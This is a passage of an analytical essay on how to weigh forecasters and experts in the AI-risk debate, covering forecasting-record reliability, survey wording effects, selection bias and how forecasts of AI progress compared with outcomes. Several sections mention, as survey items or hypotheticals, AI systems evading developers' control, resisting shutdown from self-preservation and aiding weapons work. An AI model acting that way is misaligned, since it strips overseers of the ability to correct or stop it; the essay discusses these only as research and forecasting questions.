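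The Spearman-Brown formula, which test designers use to predict how a test's reliability changes with its length, gives an idea of how long a record has to be. If a record has reliability r, one that is k times as long has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The figure of 0.75 for about 21 questions is a reliability, because it shows how well two records of that length agree. For four questions, k is 4/21, or 0.19, so the reliability is

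(0.19 × 0.75) / (1 − 0.81 × 0.75) = 0.36

With these numbers, the formula simplifies to n / (n + 7) for a record of n questions. Skill contributes the same amount to the average score however many questions there are, while luck averages out as the number of questions grows. At seven questions, skill and luck each account for half of the differences between people's average scores.

The last column of the table uses the same bell-curve assumption as before and the fact that a record's correlation with skill itself is the square root of its reliability.

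| Questions in the record | Reliability | Better record belongs to the more skilled forecaster (random pair) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.36 | 71% |
| 10 | 0.59 | 78% |
| 21 | 0.75 | 83% |
| 50 | 0.88 | 89% |
| 100 | 0.93 | 92% |

On these figures, even four questions would be more informative than an intelligence test. But this is a best case, because the estimate is based on two halves of a record made in the same period. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) measured the reliability of very short records directly, by giving 1,147 people recruited online several sets of six questions about quantities such as exchange rates. When people gave probabilities for ranges of values, the reliability of a set was between 0.06 and 0.56. The average was 0.36, compared with the 0.46 predicted by the formula. People's accuracy in the first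 survey correlated at only 0.26 with their accuracy in the fifth.

Records were more reliable when people instead gave the values they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding. The average reliability of six questions rose to 0.67, and the correlation between the two surveys rose to 0.58. By the Spearman-Brown formula, it would take about 21 questions in the first format to match six in the second. An AI researcher who publishes a range for next year's test scores may therefore reveal more about her skill than one who says a certain score is 70% likely. However, a few people gave values in an impossible order, so some of the improvement may have come from identifying those who repeatedly misunderstood the task.

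Good forecasters are harder to tell apart than a random pair. Suppose that one person always gives the true probability and another is always ten percentage points off. By the formula for the expected Brier score, the second person loses only 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 per question on average. If the true probabilities are near 50%, luck makes the gap between their scores vary with a standard deviation of about 0.2 on each question, or 0.2/√n on the average of n questions. The difference in skill, measured in standard deviations of luck, is

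0.02 / (0.2/√n) = √n / 10

The better forecaster is ahead about 69% of the time after 25 questions and about 84% of the time after 100. Being 98% sure of the right ranking would take 400 questions. In a newsletter post about *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a participant in the Good Judgment Project also estimates that it takes around 100 questions to separate skill from lucky guesses.

AI researchers don't normally make scored forecasts as part of their work, so most probably have fewer than four. If someone is one standard deviation better than average on four questions, we should expect her to be only 0.36 standard deviations better on the next four, even in the best case. For most people in the debate, the strongest predictor of accuracy, a forecasting record, is missing or too short to be of much use.

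### Choosing questions and remembering hits

Critics of forecasting records object that forecasters can pick subjects they know well, even when organisers standardise the scores. Chang and colleagues report that the Good Judgment Project trained forecasters to do this in its third year. An excellent record on elections may therefore be weak evidence of a person's judgment about AI.

A forecasting record should get the most weight on questions similar to those it covers. Knowing which questions to skip is also a skill. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite research that included some questions with no correct answer. People who skipped more of these made better forecasts on the rest, with a correlation of 0.46. So it would be a mistake to mark down an AI researcher just for refusing to give a probability of extinction.

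A more serious problem is that people become famous for single predictions that came true. In September 2011, forecasters in the tournament had to predict whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at roughly 20%, in line with how often such events had happened, and lowered their estimates as the months passed without incident. Then in December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams got an average Brier score of 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Anyone who judged the forecasters by this question alone would have chosen the untrained people, even though the trained teams were better overall.

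Simulations by Zhu and colleagues show the same pattern. When a question had a very surprising outcome, only poor forecasters who had given extreme probabilities could get a perfect score.

A single correct prediction can be weak evidence of skill. Suppose 1,000 commentators each make one bold prediction about AI. Nine hundred of them have a 2% chance of being right, and the other 100 are skilled and have a 4% chance. On average, 18 of the first group and four of the second will be right. All 22 may be credited with foresight, but only four are skilled. A correct prediction therefore raises the probability that a commentator is skilled from 10% to only about 18%.

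Contests can reward boldness in a similar way. MacKay explains that if only first place wins a prize, someone in second or third near the end should exaggerate her probabilities and hope for luck. When he was ahead, he submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated, to protect his lead. An average score over all of a person's forecasts is therefore more informative than a first prize, provided she wrote them down in advance and included her misses. The same standard applies to researchers who say they foresaw recent progress in AI.

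### Records and distant outcomes

The remaining objection is that nearly all forecasting records cover questions that resolve within about a year. Atanasov and Himmelstein accept this. They expect past accuracy to be the most valuable kind of measure in a company tournament with short-term questions, but to have low value early in a public tournament on existential risk, where they would rely most on intersubjective accuracy.

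Defenders of forecasting records can reply that forecasting skill is fairly general. When Mellers and colleagues sorted the tournament questions by region, format and duration, people who were accurate on one type tended to be accurate on the others, and a single factor explained much of the variation. However, none of these types resembled questions about an AI catastrophe decades away.

AI Impacts describes Tetlock's proposal for narrowing the gap. Organisers would also ask more precise questions that bear on the large one. For AI risk, they might ask whether, before 2029, a system will evade its developers' control for a week, or a major company will delay a release because of a failed safety test. Forecasters could then build a record on events that both the worried and the sceptical consider relevant, although someone could predict all of these events correctly and still be wrong about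 where they lead.

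## Who counts as an expert on AI risk

Most people in the debate have no useful forecasting record, so the public often relies on experts instead. These are usually AI researchers, although much of the question isn't about AI. No single profession covers everything that determines whether AI causes a catastrophe: how capable AI systems become, whether developers can align them (make them reliably pursue the goals people intend), how companies and governments respond to danger, and how well societies cope with the damage.

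| Part of the question | Example | Who knows most about it |
|---|---|---|
| How capable will systems become? | Will AI systems do nearly all AI research by 2035? | Machine-learning researchers, and economists who study what drives technical progress |
| Can developers align them? | Would a system that is better than people at science let them shut it down? | Alignment researchers |
| How will institutions respond? | Would a government halt a profitable system after a serious warning? | Policy specialists and historians of technology |
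| How robust are societies? | Could hospitals and power grids survive a large cyberattack by AI systems? | Security specialists and economists |

Surveys of "experts" on AI draw on different kinds of people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a series of monthly surveys, treats computer scientists, economists and technologists as experts. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, surveyed 350 experts, who named regulatory capture, in which AI companies gain power over the governments that should oversee them, as one of their top concerns. A machine-learning researcher has no special knowledge of how often that happens. Someone who understands a model perfectly could still be wrong about how an army will use it. For *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology asked national security practitioners what they believe AI can do, because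 officials who misjudge a model may rely on it too much or too little.

A rough calculation shows how little one kind of expertise settles. Suppose there is a 50% chance that systems become capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a 30% chance that alignment then fails, a 40% chance that institutions then fail to step in, and a 40% chance that societies then fail to cope. The overall risk is

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.024

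or 2.4%. If each figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the result could easily be wrong by a factor of 2^√4 = 4, because the squares of independent errors add up on a logarithmic scale. A machine-learning researcher who knew the first figure perfectly would reduce this only to 2^√3 = 3.3. Her range would be about 0.7% to 8%, compared with 0.6% to 10% for someone without her knowledge.

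*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also splits the risk of an AI catastrophe ("p(doom)" in slang) into four probabilities. It chooses values that reproduce the guesses of well-known researchers, which range from 0% to almost 100%, and describes these values as rough guesses too. Splitting the question can therefore show where two people disagree, but it doesn't provide evidence for the probabilities. It can also leave out routes to catastrophe. For example, a calculation that requires alignment to fail would miss the risk that a terrorist uses a perfectly obedient AI system to design a virus.

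### AI Impacts' surveys and the effect of wording

AI researchers are the experts the public hears about most, and AI Impacts surveyed them in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the last two rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in a journal in 2025. In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published the year before at one of six leading AI conferences and journals, and offered $50 for taking part. About 15%, or 2,778 people, took part. They gave randomly chosen groups different versions of many questions to see how much the wording affected the answers.

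The wording of the question greatly affected the researchers' forecasts. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. For a similar-sounding question about every occupation, the forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

| Question | Years from 2023 |
|---|---|
| Every task, all answers combined | 24 |
| Every task: "in how many years will the chance be 50%?" | 17 |
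| Every task: "how likely is it within 10, 20 or 40 years?" | 34 |
| Every occupation, all answers combined | 93 |
| Projection from progress so far in the researcher's own area | 19 |

The first four rows give the time until a 50% chance, and the last is a median. The forecast was 69 years later when the question asked about "occupations" instead of "tasks". By comparison, the forecast for all tasks moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

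Differences between the questions may explain some of the gap. The question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations followed questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. But the gap exceeded 60 years in all three surveys, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes it. They regard such effects as evidence that even the average answer is not an accurate guide.

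The questions about catastrophe had a similar problem. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Another estimated the probability that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI systems. The second event is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely, yet the median answer was 5% for the first and 10% for the second. The means were 16.2% and 19.4%, a difference that chance would rarely produce in groups of this size.

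Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how the survey framed its questions about extinction. Framing can have a large effect on people without technical training. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI fell by nearly six orders of magnitude after they saw the odds of some other unlikely events. AI researchers may be harder to sway because they work with numbers.

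AI researchers seem much less worried when asked a different kind of question. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), at University College London, think that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they asked more than 4,000 researchers to say in their own words what one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk. Tech Brew (2025) dates the survey to the summer of 2024 and reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, while 9% saw more risks.

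This doesn't contradict AI Impacts' finding that between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. A person can believe that and still worry most about criminals using AI next year. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* lists separate categories for existential risk (3.4%), alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together they could reach 12%, more than the 10.6% for malicious use, the most common worry. The true total is probably lower, because some answers seem to fall into more than one category.

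Opinion may also have changed since these surveys. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, only 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. But the two surveys worded their questions differently, which can affect the answers, as the example of tasks and occupations showed, so comparing these results is not a reliable way to measure change.

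### Incoherence as a warning sign

Checking whether a person's probabilities are coherent doesn't require knowing the outcome, so it is especially useful on speculative questions. If two of the person's answers contradict each other, the evidence can't support both.

In the preprint of the AI Impacts paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that 196 participants gave lower probabilities for later dates than for earlier ones. They treated these answers as errors and removed them, because anything that has happened by 2033 has also happened by 2043, so the probability cannot fall. Some participants had probably misread the question. Seven gave figures that added up to 100%, as if they were dividing the probability among separate periods.

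Incoherent probabilities make a forecaster less accurate. Suppose she gives an event a 30% chance of happening by 2033 but only a 20% chance by 2043. If she had said 25% both times, her total Brier score on the two questions would have been better no matter whether or when the event happened.

| Outcome | 30%, then 20% | 25% both times |
|---|---|---|
| It happens by 2033 | 2.26 | 2.25 |
| It happens between 2033 and 2043 | 1.46 | 1.25 |
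| It doesn't happen by 2043 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

A contradiction does very little direct harm in two of the three cases. It may be more useful as a sign that the forecaster has been careless in other ways.

A journalist could check whether a researcher's forecasts are consistent by asking her for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040 and by 2100, and later in the interview for the chance that humanity avoids one this century. Contradictory answers would be a reason to give her estimates less weight. Consistent answers would be weaker evidence in her favour, because a researcher could put the risk at 0% for every date, or at 99%, and still be consistent.

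### Seniority, region and time spent thinking

On the whole, the most distinguished AI researchers don't give very different answers from their colleagues, so whether to give their views more weight matters less than it otherwise would. The table combines results from the two versions of the AI Impacts paper.

| Trait | When machines can do every task | Chance of extinction or a similar outcome |
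|---|---|---|
| Citations | No significant difference | Little difference |
| Years in the field | No significant difference | – |
| Academia or industry | – | Median of 5% in both |
| Region of first degree | 11 years earlier for Asia | Median of 10% for Asia, 5% for Europe and North America |
| Thought given to the subject | – | Median of 9% for a lot, 5% for little |

Giving extra weight to highly cited researchers would therefore hardly change the survey's results on these questions. This doesn't show whether senior researchers are more accurate.

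The regional gap is harder to explain by differences in knowledge. Researchers everywhere read the same papers, and a degree from Seoul rather than Berlin gives no obvious insight into extinction risk. Upbringing, news coverage or the translation of a word such as "disempowerment" may affect the answers, but no one can tell which region's answers they distort.

Time spent thinking about AI risk is a more plausible sign of expertise, but Grace and colleagues point out that people may think about it because it already worries them. The size of the difference is also unclear. In one of the paper's tables, 71% of those who had thought a lot put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. Another table gives both groups a median of 5% for the same outcome. The tables can't both be right, because if 71% of a group answer above 10%, the group's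 median must be above 10%. The medians of 9% and 5%, which come from the separate question about extinction, are safer to use.

Only about 10% of the participants said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of machines smarter than people. This is reassuring because it means activists did not dominate the survey, but it also means that most of these AI experts were not, by their own account, experts on AI risk.

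### Familiarity with safety concepts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested this gap more directly. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Of the respondents, about two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked in AI safety. They rated how well they knew several terms from machine learning and from safety research.

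| Concept | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2% |
| Markov random fields | 41% |
| The alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% |

Scalable oversight means supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

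People who knew the safety terms were more worried. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Those more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that people overstate catastrophic risks (a correlation of −0.23).

Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the research. If so, that is a serious problem for sceptical AI researchers. Someone who thinks an off switch solves everything, and has never heard the argument that a capable system might have reasons to stop people from using it, is like Gowers's newcomer with a first-layer argument. The public should discount her opinion on this part of the question, however good her papers are.

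The other possible explanation is that only worried people learn the vocabulary. People who think astrology is nonsense seldom learn what a trine is, but they don't doubt astrology because they don't know the word. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. In Field's survey, 63% hardly knew the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AI systems, which is much of what the term means.

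The safety researchers in the sample may account for most of the correlation. There were only about ten of them, but they disagreed strongly that people overstate the risks, with an average of 1.57 on a five-point scale compared with 3.27 for academics. From these figures, being a safety researcher correlates at about −0.42 with calling the risks overstated. If it also correlates at 0.5 with knowing the term, which seems plausible, the safety researchers alone would produce a correlation of

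−0.42 × 0.5 = −0.21

That is nearly the whole of the −0.23. Among everyone else, knowing the term might have almost nothing to do with concern.

Field tried to separate the two readings with an experiment. He randomly gave people one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. If ignorance explains the lack of concern, the warnings should have made people more worried. Answers moved slightly in that direction, but not enough to rule out chance, and only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each text. The result counts against the idea that sceptics would change their minds as soon as they heard the argument, but a few minutes of reading is a poor test of what a year of study would do.

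The safety researchers, in turn, knew somewhat less than the others about the harder machine-learning concepts, and a sceptic could argue that they would worry less if they had built more systems. To find out who is right, someone would have to measure people's concern before they study AI safety or engineering, and again a few years later.

### Selection into safety research

Until someone does this, the views of safety researchers are hard to interpret, because people choose their jobs partly on the basis of what they already believe. Take 1,000 machine-learning graduates, of whom 5% think the risk of catastrophe is high. Suppose that 20% of these 50 go into safety research, but only 2% of the other 950 do. The field then gains 10 people with the high-risk view and 19 without it, so the share who hold it is

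10 / (10 + 19) = 34%

The high-risk view is about seven times as common among safety researchers as it was among the graduates, even though nobody has learned anything yet. Finding this difference in a survey would not be evidence that studying safety makes people worried.

But if 80% of safety researchers held the view, selection alone could explain it only if graduates who already held the view were 76 times as likely as the others to enter the field. If the ratio was smaller, some people must have been persuaded after they entered, or some who weren't persuaded must have left. Either evidence or colleagues could have persuaded them.

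This suggests asking researchers how their views changed. A sceptic who joined a safety team and became alarmed is more informative than someone who was already alarmed at school, because her alarm can't be why she joined. Someone who entered the field afraid and now thinks the problem is manageable is also more informative. It is best to ask what changed their minds, since the answer may be a technical result that others can check.

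### Money, reputation and shared sources

The same test for any group is to ask how common its opinion would be if its members had learned nothing on the job. Suppose that half of all qualified engineers think the risk is negligible and that they are three times as likely as the rest to join a company building advanced AI. Three quarters of the staff will then hold that view on their first day. Once they own shares, they also have a financial reason not to change their minds.

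The surveys show little sign of this. In the AI Impacts survey, academics and industry researchers gave the same median estimate of the risk, and Karanam reports that the share naming existential risk was similar in both groups. But "industry" covers many firms that don't build the most advanced systems, and AI Impacts found that industry researchers were less willing to take part. The surveys also can't show how owning a large stake in a leading AI company affects someone's judgment.

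Some AI company employees have given warnings that seem to go against their own interests. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of a real risk that AI capabilities could accelerate beyond human understanding or control, and asked the US government to support an international effort to find ways to deliberately pace AI development. A warning that could cost the speaker money is better evidence of sincerity than a reassurance that protects it. But the signers asked for the ability to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown, and a rule that bound every company would hurt their own company less than slowing down alone. They also gave no probabilities, so their signatures are evidence that many insiders take the risk seriously, but not that they have judged its size correctly.

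Warnings may also help companies by making their products sound powerful. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, denied that the fear was a marketing stunt. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers speak more mildly to the press than they do in private. If he is right, their public statements understate how worried they are. This is one former employee's account, though he gave up his job before making it.

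Reputation can be as strong an incentive as money. A professor who has spent ten years calling AI risk science fiction would be embarrassed to admit she was wrong, and so would a campaigner who has spent ten years predicting doom. A concession from either of them is therefore more informative than a restatement of their usual view. Researchers may also want to defend their field against what they see as ignorant attacks. In the 2023 survey, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. They could be right, but this is a convenient belief for people who do AI research.

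The last problem is that people who agree may all have learned from the same few sources. Many safety researchers read the same essays and one another's drafts, and sceptics often repeat the same few rebuttals. If the errors of n people have a correlation of ρ with each other, their average opinion is only as good as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. With 100 people and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to about two. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces them to about nine. So 1,171 signatures under a single text are worth far fewer than 1,171 separate judgments, and the same goes for a hundred professors who dismiss the risk for the same reason. A smaller number of people who reached similar conclusions from different evidence, such as a security specialist who has studied real attacks and an economist who has studied how firms behave under competition, could tell us more.

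## Who has been right about AI progress

Many forecasts of AI progress made since 2022 can be checked against outcomes, unlike forecasts of AI catastrophe. Researchers have compared superforecasters, AI experts and members of the public on questions such as how well AI systems would do on a mathematics test by a certain year. The results matter to the debate about risk because someone who underestimates how fast AI is improving will probably expect dangerous systems to arrive later than they do.

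### The 2022 tournament

In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT launched, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Roughly half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that ran until the end of October. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then worked in teams that mixed the two, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The second reward gave participants a reason to share what they knew.

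By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance. If accuracy follows a bell curve with the same spread in each group, a random member of the best group would beat a random member of the worst about 55% of the time.

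Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. On the same assumptions, a random participant would beat a random member of the public about 90% of the time. Some of that gap may come from effort, since the participants had signed up for four months of work. But Tetlock's study of political experts found a similar pattern, in which accuracy rose with knowledge until people were well informed and then levelled off.

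Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other continuing the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median did not clearly beat the trend rule.

### Four milestones in AI

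The two groups were less alike on AI. Three of the questions were about benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. MATH has problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU covers dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. A fourth asked when an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems did so in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened.

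| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. If we score each outcome as a yes-or-no question, the average Brier score is 1.17 for the experts and 1.64 for the superforecasters, where lower is better. Both did much worse than a forecaster who said 50% every time, who would have scored 0.5.

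Forecasters in 2022 had some excuse for being wrong, because the systems that passed these tests worked much better than anything the public had used at the time. Superforecasters who start from base rates usually expect the near future to resemble the recent past. That habit works well on most geopolitical questions, but it leads them to underestimate progress when a technology speeds up.

### Monthly forecasts since 2025

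The Forecasting Research Institute began a second project in June 2025, after three years of rapid AI progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) surveys 339 experts every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists who study technology, staff at AI companies and researchers at policy institutes.

LEAP avoids some of the problems of the AI Impacts surveys. The organisers specify in advance how they will decide the correct answer to each question, and they pay participants more for accurate forecasts, using scoring rules that reward honest probabilities. They also survey the same people again, so they can see who changes their mind. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

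Several forecasts have already proved too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by several groups, including his own as a panel member, with what had happened by October 2026. The table combines his figures with the institute's. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming test. The third row shows the length of tasks that an AI system completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

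| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 75% by 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% in 2026 (median expert) | at least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Length of task completed 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work assisted by AI | 4% at the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
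| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

In 2025, the median expert expected AI systems to take more than five years to score 75% on FrontierMath, but the systems passed that score in little more than a year.

The programming result is less certain than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the median expert's forecast for 2030. However, a reader commented that the test contained only 15 hard problems, so the model had solved five. With so few problems, luck alone could move the score about 12 points in either direction. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025, so the forecast for 2026 was too low whichever figure is right.

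Early results also tend to make forecasters look too cautious. A prediction that AI will score 75% by 2030 can prove too low in 2026, but it can't prove too high until 2030 is over. A list of forecasts proven wrong before their dates will therefore consist mostly of underestimates, even if forecasters err equally often in both directions. The forecast for the share of work assisted by AI avoids this problem because its date has passed, and it missed by less.

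Experts and superforecasters agreed on most LEAP questions. Where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress, as they had in 2022. In one exception, superforecasters predicted that AI-discovered drugs would account for 45% of sales of recently approved US drugs in 2040, while the experts predicted 25%.

Superforecasters may have been slow to recognize AI progress in 2022, but they seem to have corrected their views faster than the experts since then. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, LEAP asked both groups how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them in nine months.

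### Company leaders and the fastest forecasts

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. He thinks the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only a little, and that a forecaster would have done well to assume that whatever they promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

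This result is surprising for anyone who discounts company leaders because selling products gives them a motive to exaggerate. But they also see new systems months before the public and decide how much money goes into building the next ones, so their statements about next year's models are partly reports of what they have already seen. Their predictions about the more distant future don't have this advantage. When LEAP began, several leaders were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, while the average expert gave only a 23% chance to the panel's "rapid" scenario for 2030. It is too early to say who was right.

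Todd's ranking also depends on which forecasts he chose to include. Company leaders rarely state probabilities, so he had to judge how accurate their remarks were, whereas LEAP participants gave numbers that anyone can check. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, so he may welcome the conclusion that critics of fast forecasts were wrong. In his favour, he lists his own failures, including his forecast of a 7% chance that AI would solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics by the end of 2027.

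Some forecasters did expect faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, described month by month how AI systems might automate programming and then become superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the speed they had described. A preliminary update in July 2026 put the figure at about 75%, which means a year of the scenario's progress takes about 16 months.

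Yet even this scenario's earnings forecast was too low. In it, the largest AI company was earning at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026. According to Todd, Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion by then.

### People with short and long timelines

A survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, can show whether the people who expected the fastest AI progress were also the best at forecasting it. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025 (Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*).

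Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, helped analyse the results. The participants came mainly through social media and a newsletter, and they were not typical of AI researchers. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Most of those with AI experience had five years or less.

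| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
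| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasts were good on the whole. Participants could also give a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. On average across the seven questions, 77% of these ranges did, so the people who gave them were well calibrated overall. The ranges were least reliable for revenue, where only 58% contained the answer. Many participants had expected revenue to double or triple again, but it grew almost fivefold.

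Epoch AI then compared participants who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group predicted higher benchmark scores but was no more accurate. The group with longer timelines forecast the benchmarks slightly better, averaging 0.06 compared with −0.01 on a scale where individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 39% of the time.

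One reason is that a person's timeline depends on more than benchmarks. Two people can predict the same FrontierMath score for next year and disagree about whether a system with that score is close to replacing a mathematician, let alone a plumber. The survey tested only the benchmark predictions. Its participants also chose to take part, so few were real sceptics about AI progress, and a comparison with sceptics might have given a different result.

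### Biological capabilities

The same survey included a question closer to catastrophe, about OpenAI's rating of how much its models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The rating was "medium" at the end of 2024. The median participant gave a 30% chance that it would rise to "high" within a year, and it did. Many had argued that AI systems would struggle to invent a new kind of threat, but they overlooked that a model could also be rated "high" for giving meaningful help to people with only basic training.

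Epoch AI cites a 2025 study in which superforecasters and biology experts also greatly underestimated how much AI could help people with biological work. Most did not expect an AI system to match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model appears to have done so by spring 2025.

Knowing biology did not keep the experts from being wrong, perhaps because the answer depended on how fast AI was improving, which they knew little about. This is another case of divided expertise, since a virologist can judge whether a model's advice is correct without knowing when the next model will give better advice. The results cover only test performance and a company's rating of its own products, so they don't establish how much a would-be attacker could achieve in a real laboratory.

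### Open problems in mathematics

Nearly everyone was wrong about AI progress in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. Several groups had estimated when AI would solve another of them or an equally difficult problem.

| Forecasters | Forecast |
|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | about 27 years away, or 2050 |
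| AI researchers, December 2024 | about 2054 |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | December 2035 |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |

The first figure comes from VentureBeat's report on the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and the second from Todd, who cites a survey of more than 1,000 researchers. The third is the median of 17 forecasts on the Metaculus question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which requires the AI to work alone and a journal to publish the proof.

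In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result. The same day, Alpöge announced that he and the AI system Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs and found every step valid.

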